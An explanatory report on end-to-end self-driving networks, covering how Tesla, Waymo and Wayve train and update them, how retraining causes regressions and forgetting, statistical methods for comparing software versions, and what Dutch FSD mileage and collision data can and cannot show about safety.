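# Trust, transparency and opacity in self-driving systems that keep learning from sensor data

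## How end-to-end driving systems work and why their behaviour changes

An automated driving system is the combination of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades these systems from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation that never needs a human to take over). A supervised system (Level 2) drives while a human must watch and remain responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a supervised system. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW, which granted it a type approval, stresses that a car with FSD "is not self-driving". A driverless system (Level 4) needs no human supervising from the driver's seat, but it works only in the places and conditions its maker has set. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, operates driverless robotaxis. Tesla operates both kinds of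 system. In the June 2026 conference talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, counted 1.3 million vehicles with the supervised software and described an unsupervised taxi service in Austin, Houston and Dallas.

An end-to-end driving system uses one trained neural network, or several trained together, to turn camera and other sensor data into a driving path. The idea dates from 1988, when a small network called ALVINN produced steering commands from camera and laser range finder data. Such systems reached customers much later. According to 42HOW's *End-to-End*, Tesla released FSD version 12 in January 2024 and claimed in its notes that a single network for city streets had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code.

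The makers of such systems collect recordings from their cars, retrain the network and send out a new version, usually as an over-the-air (wireless) update. Each version consists of a fixed set of network weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its supporting software. After an update, the car may behave differently from what a driver or inspector had learned to expect, even though its mechanical parts are unchanged.

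### One camera frame in two designs

Elluswamy often shows a clip of a flooded lane. The car can drive through the puddle or move briefly into the oncoming lane, and the right choice depends on whether anything is coming and how far ahead the road is visible. The two main designs process a frame of that clip very differently.

In the older, modular design, the frame goes first to perception, where networks find and label objects such as lane lines, vehicles and, if someone has created the category, standing water. Prediction estimates where each labelled object will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a path by comparing candidates against rules such as "stay out of the oncoming lane" and "avoid standing water", and control converts that path into a steering angle and a pedal position. Engineers can read what each module passes to the next, so after a bad decision they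 can check whether perception missed a puddle or the planner gave it too little weight. But errors also pass from module to module and accumulate, as Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) point out in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. For example, if perception has no label for standing water, the planner will treat a lane with a puddle in it as empty.

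In the end-to-end design, the network receives the frame as raw pixels, along with the other cameras' frames, the recent past, the car's speed and the route. Successive layers turn these inputs into long lists of numbers called features. The features have no names, and none of them has to represent a puddle. The last layers turn the features into a path or directly into steering and acceleration. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu et al., 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, defines such a system as a "fully differentiable" program from raw sensor data to a plan or control action. Differentiable means that training can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the final error, and can then adjust all the weights together. Elluswamy roughly estimates that the Tesla network reduces two billion units of input to two outputs, the next steering command and the next acceleration.

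Chen and colleagues note that an end-to-end system may keep separate components with readable outputs, as long as training optimises them jointly for the driving task. Yoshida, in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, reports that the industry calls this intermediate design "modular" end-to-end, as opposed to "monolithic", and that the supplier Bosch favours it. Bosch keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning, but training adapts the interfaces between them, so people may not be able to read what passes from one block to the next. When an audience member asked how interpretable the interfaces were, Bosch's technology chief had no good answer.

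### Training by imitation, by reward and with language

Imitation learning trains the network to copy an expert driver. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, takes recorded pairs of a situation *s* and the expert's action *a*, and looks for weights θ that minimise the average of ℓ(π_θ(*s*), *a*). Here π_θ(*s*) is the network's output in that situation and ℓ measures how far that output is from the expert's action. The British company Wayve trained an early system this way. Its post *Learned urban driving* (2019) reports 30 hours of human driving for training, then 35 km of autonomous testing on two urban routes that were not in the training data.

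Wayve found that the mix of recordings mattered a great deal. If 95 of every 100 frames show a car going straight, a network that never steers matches the expert in 95% of frames but fails at every bend. Wayve's engineers had to rebalance the data to stop the network from learning only to drive straight at the average speed. Two other problems are harder to fix by rebalancing. A small error can carry the car into a position that no expert recorded, where the next output is likely to be worse (covariate shift). The network can also learn to respond to something that merely accompanies the right action (causal confusion), such as braking because tree branches are shaking, in Elluswamy's example.

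Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with a reward. The network tries actions and receives a score *r_t* at each step *t*. Training searches for the behaviour with the highest expected total, Σ γ^*t* *r_t*, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 for a collision ten steps ahead counts as about 35 now. Most of this training happens in simulation because the network must be free to try unsafe actions. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no end-to-end system trained by reinforcement alone had matched imitation, and they warned that simple rewards for progress and collision avoidance can encourage risky driving. The first judgement is now dated, since Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in simulation as central to the company's training, and Elluswamy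 also describes using it to correct faults. The warning still applies because whoever writes the reward decides what counts as good driving.

The newest systems also use language. A vision-language model is a network trained on images and text together, so that it can bring general knowledge to a scene. Waymo trains one using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a physically clear lane, and the language model can supply a signal to turn round or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) acknowledges that such models are too slow for real-time control and lack enough spatial awareness on their own, so they supply hints to a faster system. Tesla has shown its network reasoning in words about a closed road. In an earlier talk of the same title (February 2026), Elluswamy explained that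 much of this reasoning can happen during training and need not appear while the car is driving.

### What the companies say they run

Tesla makes the plainest claim to an end-to-end system. Elluswamy describes a single network from sensors to action, with training signals that "flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs", in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. The network can also produce other outputs that engineers use for debugging, such as detected vehicles, road boundaries and a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. Yet Tesla's undated *AI & Robotics* page still describes 48 networks and a separate planning and decision-making system. The page may be old, but people outside the company have only these two conflicting descriptions to go on. Electrek (2026) reports RDW's remark that the European version of FSD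 differs substantially from the American one.

As Waymo describes it, its foundation model passes learned features between components and sends the training signal back through all of them, which defines end-to-end learning. The model also produces readable objects and road layouts, and a separate validation layer in the car checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. By the definition Chen and colleagues use, the learned part looks like modular end-to-end driving, and Waymo rejects only the "pure" form.

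Outsiders had been guessing at this for some time. Yoshida quotes Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, who suspected that videos of Waymo cars turning into oncoming traffic pointed to a quiet trial of end-to-end software. Waymo would say only that pure end-to-end models were not enough. In the same article, Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that a robotaxi rebuilt on end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that anyone claiming the old safety record carries over would have a weak argument.

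Wayve sells its system to carmakers rather than running a fleet of its own design. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, argued for one large network that adapts quickly to each customer's application on *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital. He was describing commercial strategy and said little about the architecture. Chen and colleagues credit an early prototype from the chip maker NVIDIA, a network that turned camera images into steering commands, with reviving the end-to-end idea once graphics processors had made large networks practical.

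### The argument over a single network

One argument for end-to-end learning is that modular systems lose information when one module passes its output to the next. Elluswamy shows a car waiting for chickens to cross a road, including one straggler. A modular system would need to detect chicken legs and then forecast where the chicken will go. Engineers cannot write categories and rules for every such case, but a network trained on enough driving can use cues that no engineer listed. He adds that Tesla's first release in China drove there although the network had not been trained on any Chinese data. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that separate modules are optimised for separate targets, such as a detector's accuracy score, instead of safe driving, while joint training optimises the whole system for the final task and shares computation. Koopman is less enthusiastic but accepts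 that end-to-end learning gets the first 90% of a robotaxi working with much less labour.

He also calls it "dangerous for safety". Mauricio Muñoz of the research institute AI Sweden told Yoshida that finding where an end-to-end system went wrong is close to impossible, because the fault may lie anywhere in the data. Cummings expects these networks to do well when the road resembles their training data but to fail badly in rare situations that don't. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates.

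Neither company is a neutral source. Tesla chooses the clips it shows, and Waymo published no test results with its claim, which Axios observed favours the company with the longest head start. Their designs are also more alike than their slogans suggest, since both companies train through the whole chain and extract readable outputs. They differ in whether anything other than the driving network can reject a path. Tesla runs a copy of the network on each of two chips, which protects against a failed chip, but both copies will share any mistakes the network has learned. Waymo's validation layer provides a separate check, but Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" too, so an assessor would need evidence about both the validation layer and the driving network.

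### Four things that "keeps learning" can mean

Marketing and news reports often say that these cars keep learning. The phrase covers four different processes, and they raise different worries.

The car may react to new input during a drive, for example by slowing for a cyclist or keeping track of which vehicle reached a stop sign first. Elluswamy suggests 30 seconds of video history as a working minimum for this. Every deployed system reacts in this way, but this is not learning in the technical sense, because the weights don't change and the same input would produce much the same output tomorrow.

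The company may retrain a network away from the car and then send out an update. Tesla and Waymo both describe doing this, and this process matters most for trust. Behaviour stays the same between updates and then changes all at once in every car that receives the new version.

Tesla and Waymo both train their driving systems in data centres and test them before release. Learning inside the car would bypass that testing, which strongly suggests that the weights in a customer's car stay fixed, although neither company says so outright. Neither has published anything describing a deployed vehicle whose weights change during use, which could make cars that left the factory with identical software behave differently over time. Research has come closer to this. In Wayve's first demonstration, a car learned to follow a lane from scratch, using the safety driver's interventions as its training signal.

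The sensors may also change. Tesla has chosen to rely on cameras alone, and IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* attributes this partly to cost, since cheap cameras can go into every car sold and each car then gathers data. According to Briefly's *Inside the rise of the Elon Musk lieutenant leading Tesla's self-driving gamble*, the company dropped ultrasonic sensors in 2022 and retrained its software to work without them. Such a change alters both the network's input and how the network processes it, so evidence gathered with the old sensors may not apply to the new set.

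### From an event on the road to a new version

The data loop starts with a trigger. At Waymo, an automated "Critic", itself a trained model, flags poor driving, and riders and local communities report more. At Tesla, the trigger may be a rare object, such as a fire engine crossing, or a driver taking over. The next step is upload, which has to be selective. Elluswamy puts the fleet's output at 500 years of driving a day, or about 4.4 million hours, most of it dull motorway, so Tesla first defines what counts as interesting and collects only that. Developers then select the training data, which determines how many school buses, night scenes or roadworks it includes. Wayve's experience with straight roads suggests that this selection is one of the most consequential choices in the loop, yet outsiders hardly ever see it.

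Labelling attaches the right answer to each recording. When a system learns by imitation, that answer can be whatever a good driver did. For a flagged mistake, Waymo generates a better alternative and trains on that. Software does much of the labelling. AIwire (2023) reported that Tesla was then using about 4,000 of its 14,000 graphics processors for automatic labelling and the rest for training. In the retraining that follows, Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car, and then trains the smaller "student" models that drive the cars to reproduce the teachers' behaviour.

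Retraining can also cause unintended changes, because the same weight affects the car's behaviour in many situations. Suppose a toy network calculates a braking score by adding the weights of the features it detects: 0.1 for "object at the kerb" and 0.6 for "object moving". The car brakes when the score passes 0.8. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb has both features and scores 0.7, so the car wrongly fails to brake. A plastic bag blowing across the road has only the second feature and scores 0.6, so the car correctly ignores it. Engineers then train the network on the pedestrian, which raises both weights equally, say by 0.25, because both features are present. The pedestrian now scores 1.2 and the car brakes, but the bag scores 0.85, so the car brakes for it too. This is a regression, a situation that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. Enough plastic bags in the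 training set would have pulled the second weight back down, but engineers would have had to think of including them.

Real networks have far more weights, so the effect is harder to foresee. Elluswamy describes a "whack-a-mole problem" and argues that one network with enough capacity, trained on all the data at once, avoids most of it, though testing still has to catch the rest. Behaviour can also change without new data. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, training itself is unstable, so two runs on the same dataset may produce different networks.

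Developers test new versions largely in simulation. Tesla replays old failures with the new version, such as a night scene in which an earlier version passed too close to a man walking his dog. Waymo (2026) uses a generative model to produce artificial camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data, so a simulation can start from a real event and continue into one that never happened.

How a new version is released depends on the maker and the country. Waymo says it deploys one only after using its safety framework to confirm the absence of unreasonable risk. That judgement belongs in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Electrek notes that Tesla can ship updates without prior approval. In Europe, approval comes before release. RDW has since assessed and approved a set of changes to FSD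 Supervised, including a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

### Four kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when people who need to know why it acts as it does cannot find out. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separated three sources of opacity with spam filters and credit scoring in mind, and all three also occur in self-driving cars.

The simplest kind of opacity is secrecy, where a company knows something and does not disclose it. Chen and colleagues note that little public information exists on how firms handle version control, unit testing and data cleaning for end-to-end systems. These practices determine what an update changes. A regulator with the power to demand documents can remove this kind of opacity without any scientific advance.

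Even if a company disclosed everything about its system, including the network's weights, drivers would lack the technical knowledge to understand it. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study based on interviews with 16 American drivers of partly automated cars, found that the drivers developed their own elaborate theories to explain the car's behaviour. These theories affect when drivers watch closely and when their attention wanders, and an update can make the theories wrong overnight.

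The third source of opacity is the scale and form of learned models, which make them hard even for experts to understand. A company engineer with access to every weight and recording must still work out how two billion inputs lead to two outputs through many unnamed features. Extra outputs and probes can help if they reflect what actually produced the action.

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, adds a fourth kind of opacity, that of behaviour that emerges from interaction with an open physical environment. Burrell's examples of filters and credit scores hardly raised this problem. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, had already traced uncertainty in safety assurance to the combination of AI and an open environment. For example, if robotaxis in a city always give way at a narrow junction, local drivers might notice and begin to push in. The robotaxis might then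 brake harder and more often, and the cars behind them might start to overtake. No weight in the network contains that pattern, and a laboratory test with well-behaved simulated traffic would not produce it, so even someone who understood the network completely would have to discover it on the road.

Transparency means that a stated group can get usable information about a system, so the information required depends on the group. A regulator may need the training records and test results, while the driver of a supervised car needs to know, before setting off, that the car now handles a junction differently than it did last week.

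## Finding out what an update has changed

If a car's planner is made of written rules, an engineer can make the car leave more room when it passes cyclists by raising the minimum gap from 1.0 to 1.5 metres. The edit may have side effects, such as pushing the car over the centre line, but the engineer can search the program for everything that uses the number and list the manoeuvres it might affect. Ordinary regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after a change, relies on changes spreading only locally through a program. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that this assumption fails for autonomous systems.

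A learned planner has no single number that sets how much room the car leaves when passing a cyclist. To increase that room, engineers add recordings of drivers who pass cyclists generously and retrain the planner, which may also change how the car passes parked vans or approaches a crossing. Nobody can list in advance which manoeuvres will change, so people have to compare the old and new versions to find out.

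### Why new data alters old behaviour

The toy network that learned to brake for plastic bags went wrong because two situations shared a weight. Forgetting is the same effect on a larger scale, where training on new data destroys something the network learned earlier. If the new data contain no school buses, getting worse at handling them does not raise the measured error, so training does not correct the weights.

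In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two research planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of situations from real driving logs, one group at a time. They found that updating a planner on one group could increase its error on others, measured as the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. For Diffusion Planner, a group labelled "stationary" did most of the damage. With a retraining method that froze the original weights and trained only small added layers, average error on the other six groups rose by about 8 metres when "stationary" came last, 9.3 metres when it came first and 9.9 metres when it came fourth. This method did 1.75 to 2 times as much damage as retraining every weight, although freezing the original weights might be expected to protect old behaviour. When another group followed "stationary", training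 on it largely undid the damage. The researchers acknowledge that their training recipe may partly explain the rise in error.

The proportions of the data also affect what an update changes. When a network cannot tell two situations apart, training on squared error pushes its output towards the average of what drivers did in both. Say the training set holds 900 clips of drivers passing a parked van at 30 km/h and 100 clips at 20 km/h, so the network settles on 29 km/h. The company then adds 500 clips from narrow streets, all at 20 km/h. If the network has no feature for street width, it now passes every parked van at 26 km/h, even on wide roads, where drivers' behaviour has not changed. When Li and colleagues cut every group to 10,000 samples, the "stationary" group did about half as much damage. That also shortened the training, so the reduction can't all be attributed to the size of the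 group.

Causal confusion, such as braking for shaking branches, is harder to spot. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a classic example in which the training images include the dashboard and its brake indicator. The light is on in nearly every frame where the driver is braking, so the network learns to brake when the light is already on. It reproduces the recorded driving well but has not learned when to start braking. An update can introduce a new misleading cue of this kind. If all the new school-bus recordings come from wet mornings, the network may learn to stop for wet roads.

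Researchers have tried several ways to prevent or detect a driving network's reliance on misleading cues. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), an early system called ChauffeurNet randomly hid the car's past motion during training so that the network could not simply continue it. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) proposes checking a finished planner for cues that physics and geometry give no reason to use. This audit needs no retraining, so an assessor could in principle run it on both the old and new versions. But *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes the problem as open, and adds that when language models improve driving scores, it is unclear whether they reason about causes or have found shortcuts in the wording.

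### How much driving models forget

Li and colleagues tested their planners in closed loop, a simulation where the planner's actions affect what happens next. The updated planner did not measurably beat the version it started from in any of the 24 main runs. Over the 12 PlanTF runs, the updates turned 146 passes into failures and 56 failures into passes. These planners receive lists of objects instead of camera images, the logs came from a public dataset rather than a fleet, and the researchers had trained the "deployed" PlanTF themselves. The result is therefore a reason for caution about the method, but it cannot show that updates make commercial cars worse.

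Companies can also avoid training on new material alone, which is the riskiest part of the method. PlanTF started with a driving score of 0.528. Its score fell to 0.480 when the researchers trained it on all seven groups mixed together, and to 0.258 when they trained it on one group at a time. Training on just 512 old samples from each completed group alongside the new ones removed almost 99% of the damage that "stationary" did to Diffusion Planner when it came last. This rehearsal does not always work so well. In *H2C*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used it on networks that predict where other road users will go, and it reduced forgetting by about 23% on average.

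*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that repeated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning lowered the driving scores of planners that work directly on sensor data by 3.1 to 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment on 12,146 test scenarios, reinforcement learning without any imitation learning raised the score slightly, from 87.0 to 87.9. The component for avoiding collisions rose from 98.1 to 99.0, but the component for progress along the route fell from 81.8 to 80.9. Someone who looked only at the total score would have seen an improvement and missed that the new version had become more hesitant.

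Vision-language models can lose general knowledge while they learn to drive. For *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 images of rare scenes and asked models to name the objects that mattered. Published driving models kept only 30% to 74% of the recall of the general-purpose models they were built from. Fully fine-tuning one small model on driving data raised its score on traffic questions from 28.7 to 35.4, but lowered its recall of important objects from 36.8 to 23.6. These scores come from written answers graded by another language model, so they do not measure driving. But the paper does show examples in which a fine-tuned model overlooked kerbs and rocks that the original model had recognised, and then planned an unsafe path.

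### Comparing two versions

The comparison begins with identifying both versions exactly, by recording the supporting software, the sensors, the computer, the settings and a checksum of the weights (a short code that changes if any weight does). Neither the version number on the car's screen nor the weights alone are enough. Tesla, for example, credits a rewritten compiler and runtime, the software that runs the network on the car's chip, with making FSD react 20% faster. Careless identification can also mislead researchers. Diffusion Planner's published weights are a running average over training, but Li and colleagues updated and tested unaveraged weights. As a result, they could not say how much of one early loss came from the new data. A checksum can prove that two versions differ, but it can't show how they drive.

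Next, the assessor replays the same recordings through both versions and measures how far apart their planned paths are. This open-loop test needs few resources, covers millions of frames and requires no judgement about which path is better. However, the recording does not change in response to the planner's choices. If the new version starts braking half a second too late, the next frame still shows the car slowing, because the human driver braked, and the two versions seem to agree again. Replay also makes a causally confused network look better than it is, because the human's driving supplies the cues it depends on. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) cites research in which a simple network that used the car's own motion beat elaborate planners.

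Li and colleagues measured how misleading replay can be. The final PlanTF version had lower open-loop error than the starting version in 6 of 12 runs, but it scored lower in closed loop in all 12. A company that released any version with a better replay score would have approved six versions that drove worse in simulation, although only some of those losses were large enough to rule out chance. Replay reliably detected the versions that had collapsed, so it is useful as an early warning, but a good replay score cannot justify a release.

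In a simulation, both versions start from the same moment, and each version's braking and steering affect what happens next. The other vehicles may repeat their recorded movements, in which case a following car can run into a car that brakes early, although a real driver would have slowed down. Or they may follow a simple formula, which leaves out the impatience and bluffing of real drivers. Chen and colleagues warn that results from a simulator do not necessarily carry over to the road.

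A fixed set of scenarios can also miss situations in which the versions behave differently. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches for such situations. The program takes scenarios from real operation and makes a small change, such as adding a pedestrian. It then checks a relation that should hold between the two results, for example that the car should not go faster because a pedestrian has appeared. Testers therefore don't need to know the one correct path. The program favours scenarios in which one version breaks the relation much more badly than the other, varies those further and penalises unrealistic ones. It then derives readable if-then rules about the conditions in which the versions differ. On an end-to-end system in the simulator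 CARLA, it found more distinct severe differences than simpler searches did. It does not measure how often those conditions occur, and an unsuccessful search does not prove that no difference exists.

A separate search for variants of known failures is worthwhile. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a method that expands one failure into variants with the same underlying cause, which engineers can rerun after each update. If the new version passes the original scenario but fails the variants, the repair was too narrow.

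The new version can then run silently in cars that the old version is driving, logging what it would have done without controlling the car. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this shadow mode. It exposes the new version to current roads, live timing and situations that nobody thought to simulate. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports a test of this on embodied agents (robot-like systems, not cars), where each repetition turned up 25 problems that isolated testing had missed. But silent running has the same limitation as replay, because the old version or the human driver determines what happens next. If the new version would have edged into a junction, the test cannot show how other drivers would have reacted. To find that out, the company has to let the new version drive, ideally in a few cars first and with a tested way to restore the old one. Outsiders cannot run the silent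 comparison themselves, though a regulator could ask for the log of where the two versions differed.

### Sorting and counting the differences

Suppose both versions drive the same 10,000 simulated scenarios. The old version fails 300 and the new one fails 200. On those totals the update has cut failures by a third. The paired results contain more information:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
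|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,580 | 120 | 9,700 |
| Old version fails | 220 | 80 | 300 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The update fixed 220 scenarios and broke 120. Those 120 regressions are 1.2% of the 9,700 scenarios that the old version passed, and 60% of the scenarios that the new version fails. A driver who had learned the old version's weak spots would not know about these new failures.

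McNemar's test, which compares paired results, can show whether the overall gain could be luck. It uses only the 340 scenarios where the result changed and ignores the 9,660 where both versions had the same result. If the versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a fix as a break, so we would expect about 170 of each, with a standard deviation of √340 / 2, or 9.2. The 220 fixes are 5.4 standard deviations above that. The test statistic, which is the square of that distance, is (220 − 120)² / 340 = 29.4. Chance alone would produce a value this large or larger less than once in a million comparisons. The failure rate fell by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.4.

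So the new version is better on this set of scenarios, but the test counts a scraped kerb and an injured pedestrian equally. It also doesn't show where the regressions are. Suppose 400 of the scenarios involve a cyclist at a junction, and the update fixed 5 of these and broke 40. The same test gives (40 − 5)² / 45 = 27.2, clear evidence that the new version is worse around cyclists even though it is better overall. But if an assessor tests fifty such categories at the usual 5% level, two or three will look significant by chance, so each category needs a stricter threshold.

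Categories can also be misleading. In five of the groups that Li and colleagues used, fewer than 5% of the training samples contained the situation type the group was named after. They recommend keeping one group out of training altogether, to check how the update affects situations it did not concern. In their main run, Diffusion Planner's error on such a group rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres, even though the rehearsal method used had protected the trained groups well.

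The idea of counting regressions separately from average error comes from image classification. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) called an image a "negative flip" if the old model labelled it correctly and the new model gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of samples, which in the example is 120 / 10,000, again 1.2%. They trained the same network twice on the same images, changing only the random starting weights. Both networks reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies that replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2%.

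Yan and colleagues also offer a way to judge whether a count of negative flips is high. If the new version's failures were unrelated to the old version's, it would fail 2% of the 9,700 scenarios that the old one passed, which is 194. The actual count of 120 is 62% of that, so the new version has kept some of the old one's strengths, but less than one might hope from an update to the same system. When Yan and colleagues trained a new model with a penalty for departing from the old one, weighted more heavily where the old model had been right, negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4% and the error rate hardly changed. No comparable figure exists for a commercial driving system.

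Counting only passes and failures can miss cases where an update makes driving worse. The work on reinforced refinement counts a scenario as forgotten if its score drops at all, which would catch a car that still passes but now brakes more harshly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of negative flips to include lost robustness, where the new model still gets a case right but small disturbances can now cause an error.

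Some changes in the table may not come from the update. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that CARLA gave noticeably different results when a test was repeated from the same starting conditions. Estimates of how many tests are unstable vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reported 1% to 5%, while *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study that found one third of CARLA scenarios potentially unstable. If 1% of the 10,000 results changed between two runs of the same version, about 50 apparent regressions would appear without any update. The assessor should therefore first compare two runs of the old version, then repeat every apparent regression several times. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous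 Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests trusting results more when two different simulators agree.

Li and colleagues trained pairs of planners with the same method but different random seeds, and the members of a pair disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. An engineer has to allow for this variation before attributing a regression to the new data. A regulator doesn't have to, because the version in the cars has the fault whether the data or the random seed caused it.

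The measured change also depends on which old version is used for comparison. The usual measure of forgetting compares a planner's final performance on each group with its performance just after it learned that group. On that measure, PlanTF had changed by an undetectable 0.007 points, but compared with the version it started from, it had lost 0.135. The near-zero figure also hid many individual changes. In one tally, 116 passes had been lost and 117 gained. The right baseline for judging an update is the version now in the cars, or the last one a regulator examined, because a series of small losses can each go unnoticed.

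Finally, small test sets miss a great deal. With 56 scenarios, Li and colleagues could reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 to 0.17 on a score that runs from 0 to 1. Two updated versions of Diffusion Planner looked no worse than the original on that set. On 630 scenarios they scored 0.820 and 0.829 against the original's 0.851. (How much testing it takes to show that a version is safe is a separate and much larger problem.)

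### What release notes reveal

Most people outside Tesla have only the release notes. Tessie's *2026.27.11 release notes & statistics*, a third-party copy of Tesla's text, covers FSD version 14.3.10, released on 23 September 2026. The notes list better handling of traffic lights, small animals and emergency vehicles, less "minor tailgating" and more decisive parking. They also list a faster reaction time, which is the only measured improvement. They contain no test results and list nothing that became worse.

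Release notes are weak evidence of how the car's driving changed, but they help an assessor decide where to look. Tesla attributes its improved handling of traffic lights, including stopping at yellow lights, to training on hard examples from its fleet. An assessor could check whether the car now also brakes hard for a yellow light when another vehicle is close behind. Tesla also says in the notes that one model now serves supervised driving, robotaxis and Summon, the feature that brings a parked car to its owner, so a change made for one of these could affect the others. An assessor can't infer anything from an item's absence from the notes, since a company can list only the changes it knows about and chooses to mention.

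Version 14.3.13 may be an extreme case. In October 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* reported that Tesla was sending it out with the same notes as its predecessor. The article relies on a single post on X by Sawyer Merritt and reproduces neither set of notes, so the claim remains unconfirmed. The site concluded that the release fixed bugs and added no new capability, but this is a guess, because Tesla could reuse its notes after correcting a display fault or after retraining the whole network. An owner who read them could not tell which had happened.

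## Testing whether a new version is safe enough

Comparing two versions shows which one drives better on a given set of tests, but both could still be too dangerous to release. To judge whether the new version is safe enough, an assessor must estimate how often it will cause harm on real roads and compare that with a limit, usually the rate for human drivers. Deaths are so rare per kilometre that a car has to drive a very long way before even a record with no deaths is good evidence of safety.

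### The rule of three

Suppose each kilometre carries the same small chance λ of a death, regardless of what happened in earlier kilometres. The chance of driving *n* kilometres without a death is (1 − λ)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−λ*n*). This chance falls to 5% when λ*n* = ln 20, or when λ is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one death would be more than 95%. Driving *n* kilometres without a death therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the death rate per kilometre, a result known as the rule of three.

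RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas drove about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". They covered this distance in roughly the first two months after RDW approved the system in April 2026. (The news channel CNA first quoted the Dutch transport minister as saying 24 million miles, but CNA's *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* gives kilometres a day later.)

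RDW would surely have treated a death as relevant, so the upper bound is 3 / 24 million, or 125 deaths per billion km. If the rate for human drivers in the Netherlands were 5 per billion km, a figure used purely for illustration, the bound would be 25 times as high. The system may be far safer than that, but 24 million km is too little driving to show it. Bringing the bound down to 5 per billion km would take 600 million km without a death. At the early pace of 24 million km in two months, that would take just over four years.

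Even good systems would often fail this test. A system as safe as the assumed human driver would cause three deaths in 600 million km on average, so it would have a 5% chance of passing. A system with half the human death rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate would pass 74% of the time. A single death raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 950 million km in total to show the same thing.

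### Tesla's Dutch collision count

Collisions are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. CNA reports that Tesla counted three collisions in 23.6 million km between 10 April and 5 June, a figure RDW could not immediately confirm. That is 0.13 collisions per million km, but three collisions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If collisions follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.37 per million km, about a 14-fold difference.

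AutoWeek's *Zelfrijdende Tesla's in Nederland 3,5 keer minder vaak* breaks down Tesla's count by road type and compares it with the count for Teslas driven without FSD. The rates below are calculated from those counts.

| Road | Distance with FSD | Collisions with FSD | Collisions per million km with FSD | Collisions per million km without FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 16.6 million km | 0 | 0 (upper bound 0.18) | 0.21 |
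| Other roads | 7.0 million km | 3 | 0.43 (0.09 to 1.25) | 0.71 |
| All roads | 23.6 million km | 3 | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.37) | 0.46 |

The motorway result slightly favours FSD, since the upper bound on its collision rate is just below the manual rate. But the manual rate is itself uncertain because it comes from only 33 collisions. Tesla claims 3.4 times fewer motorway collisions with FSD but, AutoWeek notes, does not explain the figure. The FSD cars had no motorway collisions, which gives no finite ratio. At the manual rate they would have had 3.45, so Tesla may have divided by one instead of zero. On other roads, where cars meet cyclists and pedestrians, the interval for FSD's collision rate easily includes the manual rate.

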